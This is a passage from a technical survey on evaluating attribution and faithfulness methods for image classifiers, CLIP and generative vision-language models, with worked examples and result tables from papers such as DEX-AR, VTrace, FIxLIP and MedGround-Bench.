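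Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change one property of an image in small steps instead. They track the output $F$ over a series of edited images $I_x$ and average the size of its slope:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left| \nabla_x F(I_x) \right|$$

They tested this on classifiers of cats and dogs. Two were trained on pictures in which fur colour indicated the species, and changing the fur from light to dark changed their answers but not that of an unbiased classifier. But the average slopes were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so the score alone barely separates them. The full curve is more informative, and editing in small steps makes it easier to notice when the editing model has changed something else.

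### What a caption heatmap leaves out

A heatmap for a whole caption shows which regions contributed to the similarity, and word scores show which words did. Neither shows which word CLIP matched with which region. The table gives two possible sets of contributions from region-word pairs for a photograph of a dog beside a sofa and a caption that mentions both.

| Region | Correct match: "dog" | Correct match: "sofa" | Swapped match: "dog" | Swapped match: "sofa" |
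|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sofa | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In both cases, each region and each word has a total of 2, so the heatmaps and word scores are identical, even though CLIP has matched "dog" with the sofa in the second case. A separate heatmap for the text "dog" might reveal the mistake, but it would explain CLIP's similarity score for a different text.

### Second-order attributions

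Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended Integrated Gradients to score the pairs. For an image $a$, a caption $b$ and the similarity $f$, they start from

$$f(a, b) - f(r_a, b) - f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)$$

where the reference $r_a$ is a black image and $r_b$ is a text of padding tokens. The subtractions remove what either input contributes without the other. For example, if the four similarities are 0.30, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.04, the remainder is 0.21. The method divides this remainder among pairs of image feature $i$ and text feature $j$:

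$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left( \sum_k J^a_{ki} J^b_{kj} \right) (b - r_b)_j$$

$J^a$ and $J^b$ contain the derivatives of the two embeddings, averaged as in Integrated Gradients. The sum over $k$ runs over the embedding's components. Summing over the features within each patch and each word piece then gives one score per pair.

Moeller and colleagues treat the terms that involve reference inputs as close to zero, so the attribution scores add up to roughly the whole similarity. This may be a poor approximation. In Cui and Fan's example, mismatched images and captions still had about half the similarity of the correct pairs, and a black image may have a similar level of similarity to a caption.

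Their first test deletes and inserts image patches while keeping the caption intact, and measures the similarity between image and caption. The second selects the word for an object and applies the pointing game to the object's box. This second test used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k, which also contains captioned photographs, and 500 from HNC. The table gives results for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. Interaction-CAM is a related gradient method, InteractionLIME fits a simple model to altered inputs, and ITSM multiplies patch and word embeddings, here taken from a hidden layer. The last two columns are in percent, and energy is the median share of positive attribution inside the box.

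| Method | Patch deletion | Patch insertion | Pointing game | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order attributions | 16.33 | 24.43 | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 54.6 | 38.6 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| ITSM | 20.91 | 20.60 | 38.1 | 29.8 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | – | – |

The three rival methods ranked patches hardly better than a random order, so they are weak baselines for that task. InteractionLIME did much better on words. For a CLIP model trained on LAION and fine-tuned on COCO, it beat the second-order attributions in both the word-deletion and word-insertion tests.

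Patch deletion with a fixed caption also does not test which word is paired with which region. In the example with the dog and the sofa, the correct and the swapped scores rank the regions identically, so they would get the same result. The pointing game distinguishes them because the peak for the word "dog" has to fall on the dog. But as with classifiers, a faithful map can miss the box if CLIP relies on the surroundings. Moeller and colleagues examined the COCO cases with less than 20% of the attribution inside the box and found that about half came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects often appear together.

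A more direct test of pairing used COCO images with two different objects, each appearing once. The score between a word and its own object's box was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. Swapped scores would fail this test. The remaining third of the mismatched word-box pairs may include errors of the method, or cases where CLIP treats the other object as supporting evidence.

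Moeller and colleagues also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one, which avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. On HNC, CLIP's similarity fell for 89.1% of the altered captions, but the score between the replaced word and the original object's box fell for only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of cases, the similarity fell but the score for the responsible pair did not. On a small set of hand-made COCO captions, both fell about 95% of the time.

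The scores apply to the second-to-last layer of each encoder, where a patch's representation already contains information from other patches. A high score at the dog's position may therefore depend partly on the sofa. Moeller and colleagues say that their attributions are not guaranteed to be faithful.

### FIxLIP: scoring pairs by hiding patches and words

FIxLIP measures pairs by removal instead of gradients. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hide random sets of patches and words and record the similarity $\nu(M)$ for the set $M$ that stays visible. They then fit a formula with one score for each patch or word and one for each pair:

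$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

With one patch and one word, the pair's score is $\nu(\text{both}) - \nu(\text{patch}) - \nu(\text{word}) + \nu(\text{neither})$, the same four-term difference that Moeller and colleagues start from. FIxLIP also scores pairs of patches and pairs of words. A ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so for large models FIxLIP scores only some, such as those among the 72 highest-ranked patches and tokens.

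Because CLIP encodes images and captions separately, the sampling takes less computation. Comparing each of 100 masked images with each of 100 masked captions gives 10,000 similarities from 200 encodings.

Baniecki and colleagues measure the fit by the expected squared error, which they call $p$-faithfulness:

$$\mathfrak{F}_p = \mathbb{E}_M \left[ \left( \nu(M) - \hat{\nu}(M) \right)^2 \right]$$

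Each patch and word stays visible with probability $p$. Setting $p$ above 0.5 makes nearly complete inputs more likely, and these are closer to CLIP's training data. FIxLIP minimises this error, so a low error is not independent evidence for FIxLIP. The best formula with pair scores always fits at least as well as the best one without them, because setting every $e_{ij}$ to zero gives the simpler formula.

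Their version of insertion and deletion tests the pairs better because it changes the image and the caption together. It uses the fitted formula to search for the sets of patches and words with the highest and lowest predicted similarity, then compares the resulting curves. Suppose only one region of the photograph of the dog and the sofa, and one word of its caption, may stay visible. Separate totals don't favor any combination, so a selection based on them may keep the dog and the word "sofa", which contribute nothing together. A selection based on correct pair scores would keep the dog and the word "dog". On MS COCO and ImageNet, second-order methods such as FIxLIP outperformed first-order ones in these tests and in a pointing game adapted to pairs.

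Like CCI, FIxLIP has an advantage in such tests because it learns its scores by masking. Its results also depend on $p$ and on what replaces the hidden patches. A caption missing half its words may also be ambiguous.

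## Tests for vision-language models that write answers

A deletion test for a generative vision-language model must measure how removing pixels affects the text the model writes. Researchers usually fix one response and track its probability as they remove pixels. That probability may hardly change if the model can predict the response from the question and common language patterns. The test then provides little information about an attribution map, however good the map is.

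### Fixing the response

A tester could instead let the model write a new answer after each removal and compare it with the old one. Bousselham and colleagues, who developed the attribution method DEX-AR, argue against this. With part of the picture missing, a model may answer "a bird" instead of "a coucal". A score that counts shared words treats this correct answer as a failure, while a score based on similar meaning changes little despite the lost detail.

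With a fixed response $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the model does not write anything during the test. At each position it receives the altered image $v'$, the question $x$ and the earlier tokens of the response, and the test records the probability of the next token. The likelihood of the response is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$f = \exp\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid v', x, y_{<t}) \right)$$

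Its reciprocal, $1/f$, is the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Suppose we ask a model about the colour of a bus in one photograph and of a banana in another. It answers "The bus is blue" and "The banana is yellow", and gives each word a probability of 0.9. The test then hides the bus or the banana. The first three words in each answer stay at 0.9 because the question suggests them. "Blue" drops to 0.1, but "yellow" only drops to 0.8, because most bananas in the training texts were yellow.

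| Answer | Colour word, intact | Colour word, hidden | Likelihood, intact | Likelihood, hidden | Perplexity, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus is blue | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| The banana is yellow | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

Hiding the banana barely affects the model's answer, so every attribution map of that photograph gets nearly the same deletion score. A faithful explanation would attribute the answer to the question and the model's knowledge of bananas, which a map of the image cannot show.

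The bus example also shows how averaging over tokens dilutes the effect. The probability of "blue" falls to a ninth, but the likelihood of the whole answer falls by less than half. In a longer response that mentions "blue" twice, the second mention would be easy to predict from the first, even without the image. Later tokens within a word can be predictable in the same way. In an example from Bousselham and colleagues, a model writes "suitcase" as the tokens "suit" and "case", and DEX-AR gives a clear map for "suit" but almost no attribution for "case".

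*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* avoids the averaging by asking whether an object is in the picture and tracking only the first token of the answer. The method searches for a small set of regions behind a mistaken "yes" and uses them as a mask to correct the answer. On RePOPE, these masks corrected 94.4% of the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% of those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. This shows that the masks affect the answer, but on a yes-or-no question, any mask that flips a wrong answer also corrects it. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the success rate of random masks of the same size.

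### DEX-AR and its perplexity curves

DEX-AR measures how each token's logit would change if the model attended more to a given part of the image. It computes this gradient in every layer, using the logit that the layer's own features would produce. An attention head gets more weight if its largest gradient falls on the image rather than on the text. DEX-AR weights the answer's tokens in the same way, so words such as "the" contribute little to the final map.

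To test the maps, Bousselham and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average colour, in steps of 10%, and measured the perplexity of the correct answer. They divided each value by the perplexity for the intact image and computed the area under the curve. Perplexity rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, so when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first, a larger area indicates a better map. In the original deletion test, a smaller area is better.

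The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 questions from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. For each model, the table compares DEX-AR with the best other method when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first.

| Model | ImageNet, best other | ImageNet, DEX-AR | VQAv2, best other | VQAv2, DEX-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13.50 | 18.10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PaliGemma | 1.86 | 2.71 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
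| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.17 | 2.31 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Florence-2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If removing pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area from 0 to 90% would be 0.9. (Bousselham and colleagues give two formulas for the ratio, one of which exponentiates the perplexities first, but both lead to 0.9.) On VQAv2, three of the four models score only slightly above 0.9, probably because they can often guess the answers without the picture. Poor maps are a less likely explanation, because any order of removal destroys most of the picture by the last steps. VQAv2 therefore probably does little to distinguish the methods.

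With Florence-2 on ImageNet, every method scored below 0.9, which means removing the supposedly important pixels tended to make the correct answer more likely. The choice of text may explain this. Bousselham and colleagues prompted Florence-2 for a detailed description, so a bare class name may have been an unlikely response. DEX-AR is also designed to explain the words a model generates, so scoring the correct answer creates a mismatch whenever the model would have written something else.

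The large ImageNet scores for BakLLaVA also need careful interpretation, because perplexity has no upper limit and a few images can dominate the average. If nine images are unaffected and the perplexity of a tenth rises a hundredfold, the average ratio is 10.9. The reverse test, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, is a useful check. Integrated Gradients scored 13.50 in the first test and 12.77 in the reverse test, where lower is better, so its pixel ranking hardly mattered. The ranking mattered much more for DEX-AR, which scored 18.10 in the first test and 2.48 in the reverse test.

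Bousselham and colleagues tested the weighting of tokens separately. They wrote answers such as "I see a bus as well as a car" for PASCAL VOC images and labelled the object names as content and the other words as filler. Their signal-to-noise score compares attribution on content with attribution on filler. Weighting both heads and tokens raised it from 9.2 to 96.1. The labels reflect human judgement about which words should depend on the image, so this is a test of plausibility. For example, the labels count "as well as" as filler, but a model may write those words after "I see a bus" only because it has detected a second object.

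### Six reasoning benchmarks with the model's own response

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, scored the model's own response instead of the correct one. They had Qwen3-VL-8B reason step by step about questions from six benchmarks: MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles. They kept each response fixed, including the written reasoning, and tracked its likelihood. Because this method does not need a correct answer, they could also test explanations of the model's mistakes.

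Their image-only test blurs regions of the image in order of attribution. The joint test ranks image regions and question tokens together, and replaces the question tokens with padding tokens, which carry no content. Both tests divide the ranked tokens into 20 groups and change one group at a time. The table gives the areas under the deletion and insertion curves for MMStar, whose creators chose questions that need the image. As in the original tests, lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

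| Method | Image-only, deletion | Image-only, insertion | Joint, deletion | Joint, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.458 | 0.505 | 0.325 | 0.371 |
| HETA | 0.463 | 0.497 | 0.245 | 0.489 |
| Attention rollout | 0.439 | 0.539 | 0.273 | 0.501 |
| AttnLRP | 0.384 | 0.563 | 0.219 | 0.529 |
| FlashTrace | 0.394 | 0.555 | 0.204 | 0.554 |
| VTrace | 0.352 | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0.581 |

Yuan and colleagues' method, VTrace, came first on all six benchmarks in both tests. On average, it beat the strongest rival by 9.3% on deletion and 6.8% on insertion in the image-only test, and by 18.0% and 7.1% in the joint test. The comparison doesn't include a random order as a baseline, but a likelihood that changed at a steady rate would give an area of 0.5, so ReAGent and HETA were probably little better than chance in the image-only test.

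VTrace is designed for evidence that reaches the answer through the written reasoning. Suppose an image patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge" in the reasoning, which in turn contributes 0.8 to the answer. The total is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. If the matrix $W$ holds all the direct contributions from earlier tokens to later ones, the sum over all paths is

$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

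In one example, the relevant patch, which shows an officer's cap, ranks 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd when VTrace adds up all paths. Leaving out the indirect paths also made the scores clearly worse, with average image-only insertion falling from 0.631 to 0.578.

However, the test does not directly check the paths through the reasoning. When it removes the cap, the word "badge" stays in the frozen text, so the removal cannot affect the answer by changing that word. The score does include the cap's effect on the probability of "badge", because it averages over every token of the response. Checking the path from "badge" to the answer would require the model to rewrite its reasoning, which brings back the problem of comparing different texts.

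Another limitation is that the scores measure how well a map orders the evidence but not how much the image mattered. Yuan and colleagues rescale the deletion curve for each response separately, so that every curve runs from 1 to 0, whereas Jeanneret and colleagues rescaled an average curve over all test images. In the example above, removal lowers the likelihood by 0.38 for the bus and by 0.03 for the banana. If the first half of the removals causes four fifths of the fall in both cases, both curves run from 1 to 0.2 to 0 and have the same area, 0.35. When the total fall is tiny, the rescaled curve may mostly show noise.

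VTrace already computes the missing quantity. To put image and text scores on one scale, it measures the fall in the response's log-probability when it masks the whole image ($D_I$), the whole question ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). It gives the image a share based on the Shapley value:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

If the three falls are 2, 5 and 6, then $\phi_I = 1.5$ and the question's share is 4.5, so the image gets a quarter of the credit. Reporting $D_I$ beside each curve would show which answers the model could have guessed. The scaling also gives VTrace some advantage in the joint test, which measures the same kind of fall. This advantage seems small, since average joint deletion is 0.187 with the scaling and 0.200 without it. The scaling does not affect the image-only results.

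Two smaller choices also affect the scores. Yuan and colleagues never let a deletion curve rise, so an accidental dip lowers the rest of the curve. They also rank tokens by the absolute value of their attribution scores, so the test may remove evidence against the response early, as it can when a method squares its scores. This ranking does not affect VTrace, which keeps only positive contributions.

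### Checking which objects an answer depends on

Before researchers tested attribution maps for long responses, they tested whether question-answering models used the right objects. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) proposed a metric for this in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*. The metric suits models that receive an image as a list of detected objects, because a tester can remove an object from the list without blanking out part of the image.

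The model answers each question three times: with all the objects, with only those relevant to the question, and with only the others. An answer counts as well grounded if the model repeats it when given only the relevant objects and changes it when given only the others. The answer "yellow" for the banana would fail, because the model would still give it without the banana. The metric's name includes "faithful" and "plausible" because it tests both whether the model relies on the objects and whether people consider them relevant. It evaluates the model rather than an attribution map.

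### MedGround-Bench

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used similar reasoning to build reference regions for attribution maps. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, starts from 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" The questions come from three datasets of chest X-rays in which boxes mark each finding. A box shows where a finding is but not whether a given model used it, so Xiong and colleagues filtered the questions separately for each model:

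1. Keep a question only if the model answers it correctly.
2. Have RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, repaint the boxed region without the finding. Keep the question only if the model's answer changes.
3. Have RadEdit repaint everything outside the box, once with the prompt "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality". Keep the question only if the answer stays the same both times.

MedGround-Bench is therefore a localisation test with direct support for its main assumption. The changed answer in step 2 is evidence that the model needed something in the box, and step 3 makes it less likely that just any edit would have changed it. Repainting also keeps the X-ray more natural than a black square would, although the edited image may still be out-of-distribution.

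Six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters answered each question twice, once with only yes or no and once after step-by-step reasoning. The filter kept 1,880 direct answers and 2,060 reasoned ones, or about 5% of the question-model pairs in each mode. Every question concerns a finding that is present, so a model that always answers "yes" would pass step 1. On the ImaGenome dataset, Gemma3-4B gave the correct direct answer 84.7% of the time, but only 3.0% of the questions passed all three steps. For MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, the figures were 57.9% and 19.9%. Answers may have been discarded because the model tends to answer "yes", because it used evidence outside the box or because the edit failed to remove the finding.

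Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and found that none was consistently faithful. They also tested their own method, MedFocus, which blacks out anatomical regions, such as the left lung, one at a time and reports the region whose removal most lowers the probability of the fixed answer. The table gives, in percent, the IoU with the reference boxes for direct answers and the precision, which is the share of the highlighted area inside those boxes.

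| Method | ImaGenome, IoU | ImaGenome, precision | VinDR-CXR, IoU | VinDR-CXR, precision | PadChest-GR, IoU | PadChest-GR, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 50.4 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 33.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.9 |
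| Asking the model | 8.2 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.1 |

Gradient-weighted attention covered the reference boxes almost completely in all three datasets, and its precision equaled its IoU. It apparently highlighted nearly the whole X-ray, so an uninformative map would score about the same. No other existing method had a higher IoU on either ImaGenome or PadChest-GR.

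Part of this failure comes from how Xiong and colleagues turned maps into boxes. They kept only the top tenth of the scores in each map, although the reference boxes in ImaGenome fill roughly 39% of the image. Tuning this cut-off for three of the methods raised the average IoU to 25.3% for a method based on attention heads, 25.8% for occlusion and 26.4% for Integrated Gradients. Highlighting the whole image would score about 26.3% on the same questions, so tuning did not make the maps informative by this measure. MedFocus averaged 37.9%.

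Some methods look better when measured by precision. A random highlight would have a precision of about 39%, 8% and 23% in the three datasets, while occlusion reached 60%, 22% and 44%. Precision also fits the ground truth better, because the filter shows only that the model needs something in the box, not that it uses the whole box.

When the researchers asked each model to mark the region that supported its answer, the marked regions did worse than a random highlight. On ImaGenome, only 15% of the marked area lay inside the reference boxes.

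MedFocus has advantages in this comparison because it reports whole anatomical regions as boxes, as the reference does, and takes its list of regions from ImaGenome. Like the filter, it also defines evidence as whatever changes the answer when removed. Its lead on PadChest-GR suggests that the gain is not specific to ImaGenome, but on VinDR-CXR its IoU was only slightly higher than occlusion's, and its precision was lower.

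Xiong and colleagues note that the model may have used evidence outside a retained region, so a faithful map may highlight that evidence too. The filter can also exclude findings that people judge from the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. Because each model has its own set of retained questions, differences between models may come partly from the questions.

### Two meanings of faithful reasoning

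Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an explanation. Researchers call such reasoning "faithful" in two senses. The word can mean that the text describes the image correctly, or that it reflects what the model actually used to reach its answer, which is the sense used for attribution maps.

A model may write "The banana in the picture is yellow, so the answer is yellow" when it would have given the same answer without the picture. This explanation describes the image correctly but is misleading about how the model reached its answer. A model may also misread a sign that says "SHOP", write "The sign says STOP" and answer on that basis. In that case, the explanation correctly shows where the answer came from, even though it is wrong about the image.

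To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. A person or another model comparing the reasoning with the image can check only whether it describes the image accurately.

### Reasoning with zoomed-in crops

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, used both approaches to study models that can zoom in while they reason. Such a model writes some text, requests a crop of the image, receives it as further input and continues. The researchers changed either the text or the crops and measured the effect on accuracy.

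GPT-4o inserted one mistake into the text that supported a wrong option, and repeated it consistently. The researchers replaced each image crop with one from another part of the image, keeping its overlap with the original below an IoU of 0.1. The table gives results for V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs. It shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, and GPT-4o's relevance and sufficiency scores for the original crops in percent.

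| Model | Change after text mistake | Change after wrong crop | Relevance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | -13.09 | -1.05 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | -8.20 | -1.64 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| SCCM | -17.80 | -3.66 | 61.3 | 75.9 |

SCCM is the version that Liu and colleagues trained themselves. They conclude that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner make little use of the crops. These interventions test faithfulness to the model, but changing the text is the stronger one, because the altered text asserts a wrong answer, whereas a misplaced crop usually just lacks the evidence. The full photograph also remains in the input, and the unchanged text may already describe what the original crop showed, so a model could have used the crop when it first wrote the reasoning and no longer need it. A crop edited to show the wrong option, such as a red cart in place of a green one, would match the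 text mistake more closely.

Accuracy also stays the same when changes cancel out, for example if five answers become wrong and five others become right. SCCM's drop of 3.66 points, or 7 of the 191 questions, was statistically significant ($p = 0.016$). The drops for the other two models were not significant.

GPT-4o judges both relevance and sufficiency. For relevance, it receives the crops, the question and the model's answer, and judges whether the crops support the whole answer. For sufficiency, it receives only the crops and the question, and the crops pass if it answers correctly. Liu and colleagues ran each judgement five times and took the majority result.

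Sufficiency and relevance both measure the cropped picture. Sufficiency does not depend on the tested model's answer, so a model can score 100% by requesting perfect crops and ignoring them. Relevance takes the answer into account but not how the model reached it, and Liu and colleagues say that it concerns the stated reasoning rather than the underlying reasoning. They also trained SCCM with a reward for crops that another model judged sufficient, so its high sufficiency shows that the training worked. The larger effect of a wrong crop is better evidence that SCCM uses the crops.

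The researchers checked GPT-4o against people on all V\* Bench cases and samples from HR-Bench, which has even larger images. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judgement | V\* Bench, agreement | V\* Bench, kappa | HR-Bench 4K, kappa | HR-Bench 8K, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 90.1% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 90.8% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

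This is good agreement, but the errors are not random. GPT-4o was stricter than people about relevance. On V\* Bench, people judged 37.2% of Pixel-Reasoner's crops relevant, while GPT-4o judged 26.2% relevant. People ranked the three models in the same order as GPT-4o on both measures, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro when it replaced GPT-4o as the judge. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

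### Model judges for each step of the reasoning

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, test ordinary written reasoning, without crops. A judge model first describes the image, then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception ("There are two dogs") or inference ("So the answer is B"). It then marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image. The final score is the unfaithful perception rate:

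$$\mathrm{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

To check the judges, two people annotated 300 samples of reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives each judge's intraclass correlation with the human annotations, where 1 means perfect agreement. Uppaal and colleagues regard values above 0.6 as acceptable.

| Judge | Is the step perception? | Is it true to the image? |
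|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The better judges reliably identified which steps describe the picture but were less reliable at checking whether the description was right. Newer models may do better. The gap between 0.66 and 0.69 is too small to rank the judges on 300 samples, and these values can't be compared with the kappas for GPT-4o, which are a different statistic from a different task. A judge may also share the biases of the model it checks. If both tend to describe bananas as yellow, the judge may accept "The banana is yellow" for a picture of a green one.

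UPR measures only how accurately the reasoning describes the picture. Uppaal and colleagues point out that a model can go straight from its internal features to an answer and write the reasoning afterwards to justify it. A UPR of zero would not rule this out.

They also used a judge to improve the reasoning by having the model rewrite any perception step the judge flagged as false. On MMVP, a benchmark of visual details, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge lowered ThinkLite-VL's UPR from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. Using Qwen2.5-VL-72B lowered the UPR to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%.

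Claude 4 Sonnet measured these rates, and a related model found the errors. In a separate test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels matched Claude 4 Sonnet's almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.8% for unfaithful steps. Both models' labels matched human labels much less closely, so part of the models' agreement may come from shared mistakes. Some of the fall in UPR may therefore reflect steps rewritten to pass Claude's check rather than to fit the picture.

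## Comparisons across methods, models and metrics

Most results so far come from tests of a few attribution methods on one or two models. Larger comparisons, which apply the same metrics to many methods, consistently show that no method is best everywhere. Their results differ on which methods do well and on whether a ranking from one model holds for another.

### Four large comparisons

Li and colleagues (2023) used their benchmark M4 to test attribution methods on image and text classifiers. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, which covers photographs, medical volumes and 3D point clouds, with 7,560 combinations of data, model, method and metric. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta-Rank, which combines rankings from many settings into one leaderboard. *A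 Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared results on ordinary photographs with those on medical images. The table gives the scope of each comparison for two-dimensional images.

| Comparison | Methods | Models | Datasets | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| LATEC | 17 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Meta-Rank | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1, with two removal orders |
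| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

M4's five metrics include infidelity and four scores for which higher is better. The first of these is AOPC, the average drop in output, and the second is the area between the curves for the two removal orders. The consensus score measures how closely a map resembles the average of one method's maps for nine different models. For the last, Li and colleagues trained models on images where a small planted patch reverses the label, and measured how well the map finds the patch. These are the results for ResNet-50:

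| Map | Drop, top-ranked first | Area between orders | Consensus | Infidelity | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

All three methods beat random maps, though Grad-CAM does so only narrowly in the first column. Grad-CAM has the best score in three columns, and each of the other methods has the best score in one. The consensus score is the weakest evidence of faithfulness, because a model that relies on unusual cues should have an unusual map.

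To find the best method overall, Li and colleagues standardised each metric within each model and added up the results. Grad-CAM came first on ResNet-50, but Integrated Gradients came first on the deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The ResNet-50 result depends on planted-patch scores that differ by only 0.002 across the three methods. Standardising gives this difference as much weight as the differences on the other metrics. Without the planted-patch score, SmoothGrad would come first.

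To measure how much the metrics in LATEC disagree, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks each method received from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. For the 11 faithfulness metrics, the ranks passed this test in 44% of cases on average. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images, passed in every case, and occlusion passed in none. Eleven metrics are too few to detect modest agreement, so a failed test doesn't prove that the ranks were random.

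Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice. On images, its average rank among the 17 methods was 5.9 for faithfulness and 4.2 for stability. DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, ranked higher on faithfulness, at 4.8. Expected Gradients came last on all three complexity metrics, which give better scores to maps that concentrate on few pixels.

Those three metrics agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because the metrics treat each pixel separately. As a result, they rate a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region and rank Grad-CAM's maps among the most complex. Metrics can therefore agree closely because they share a flaw.

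### Grad-CAM and occlusion in the 2026 comparison

Kowsar and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP ViT-B/32 on 5,000 ImageNet images and ten datasets from MedMNIST v2, a collection of small medical images. They ranked the 11 methods on each of six metrics and averaged the ranks, so 1 is the best possible score and 11 is the worst. The table shows four of the methods. The CT results are averages over three datasets.

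| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT, ImageNet | ViT, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 5.83 | 4.50 |

With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best average rank on ImageNet and the worst on CT images. With the vision transformer, it ranks near the top on both. Occlusion ranks first overall on CLIP, helped by good results on skin, microscopy and ultrasound images, but it leads Grad-CAM by only about 0.4 of a place across the 11 datasets.

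Kowsar and colleagues discarded CLIP's text encoder and computed the maps from the image encoder alone. Because the test never compares an image with a class name, the CLIP results are not evidence about zero-shot classification. A method that does well here could still fail to show why CLIP matched a picture with "polar bear" rather than "brown bear".

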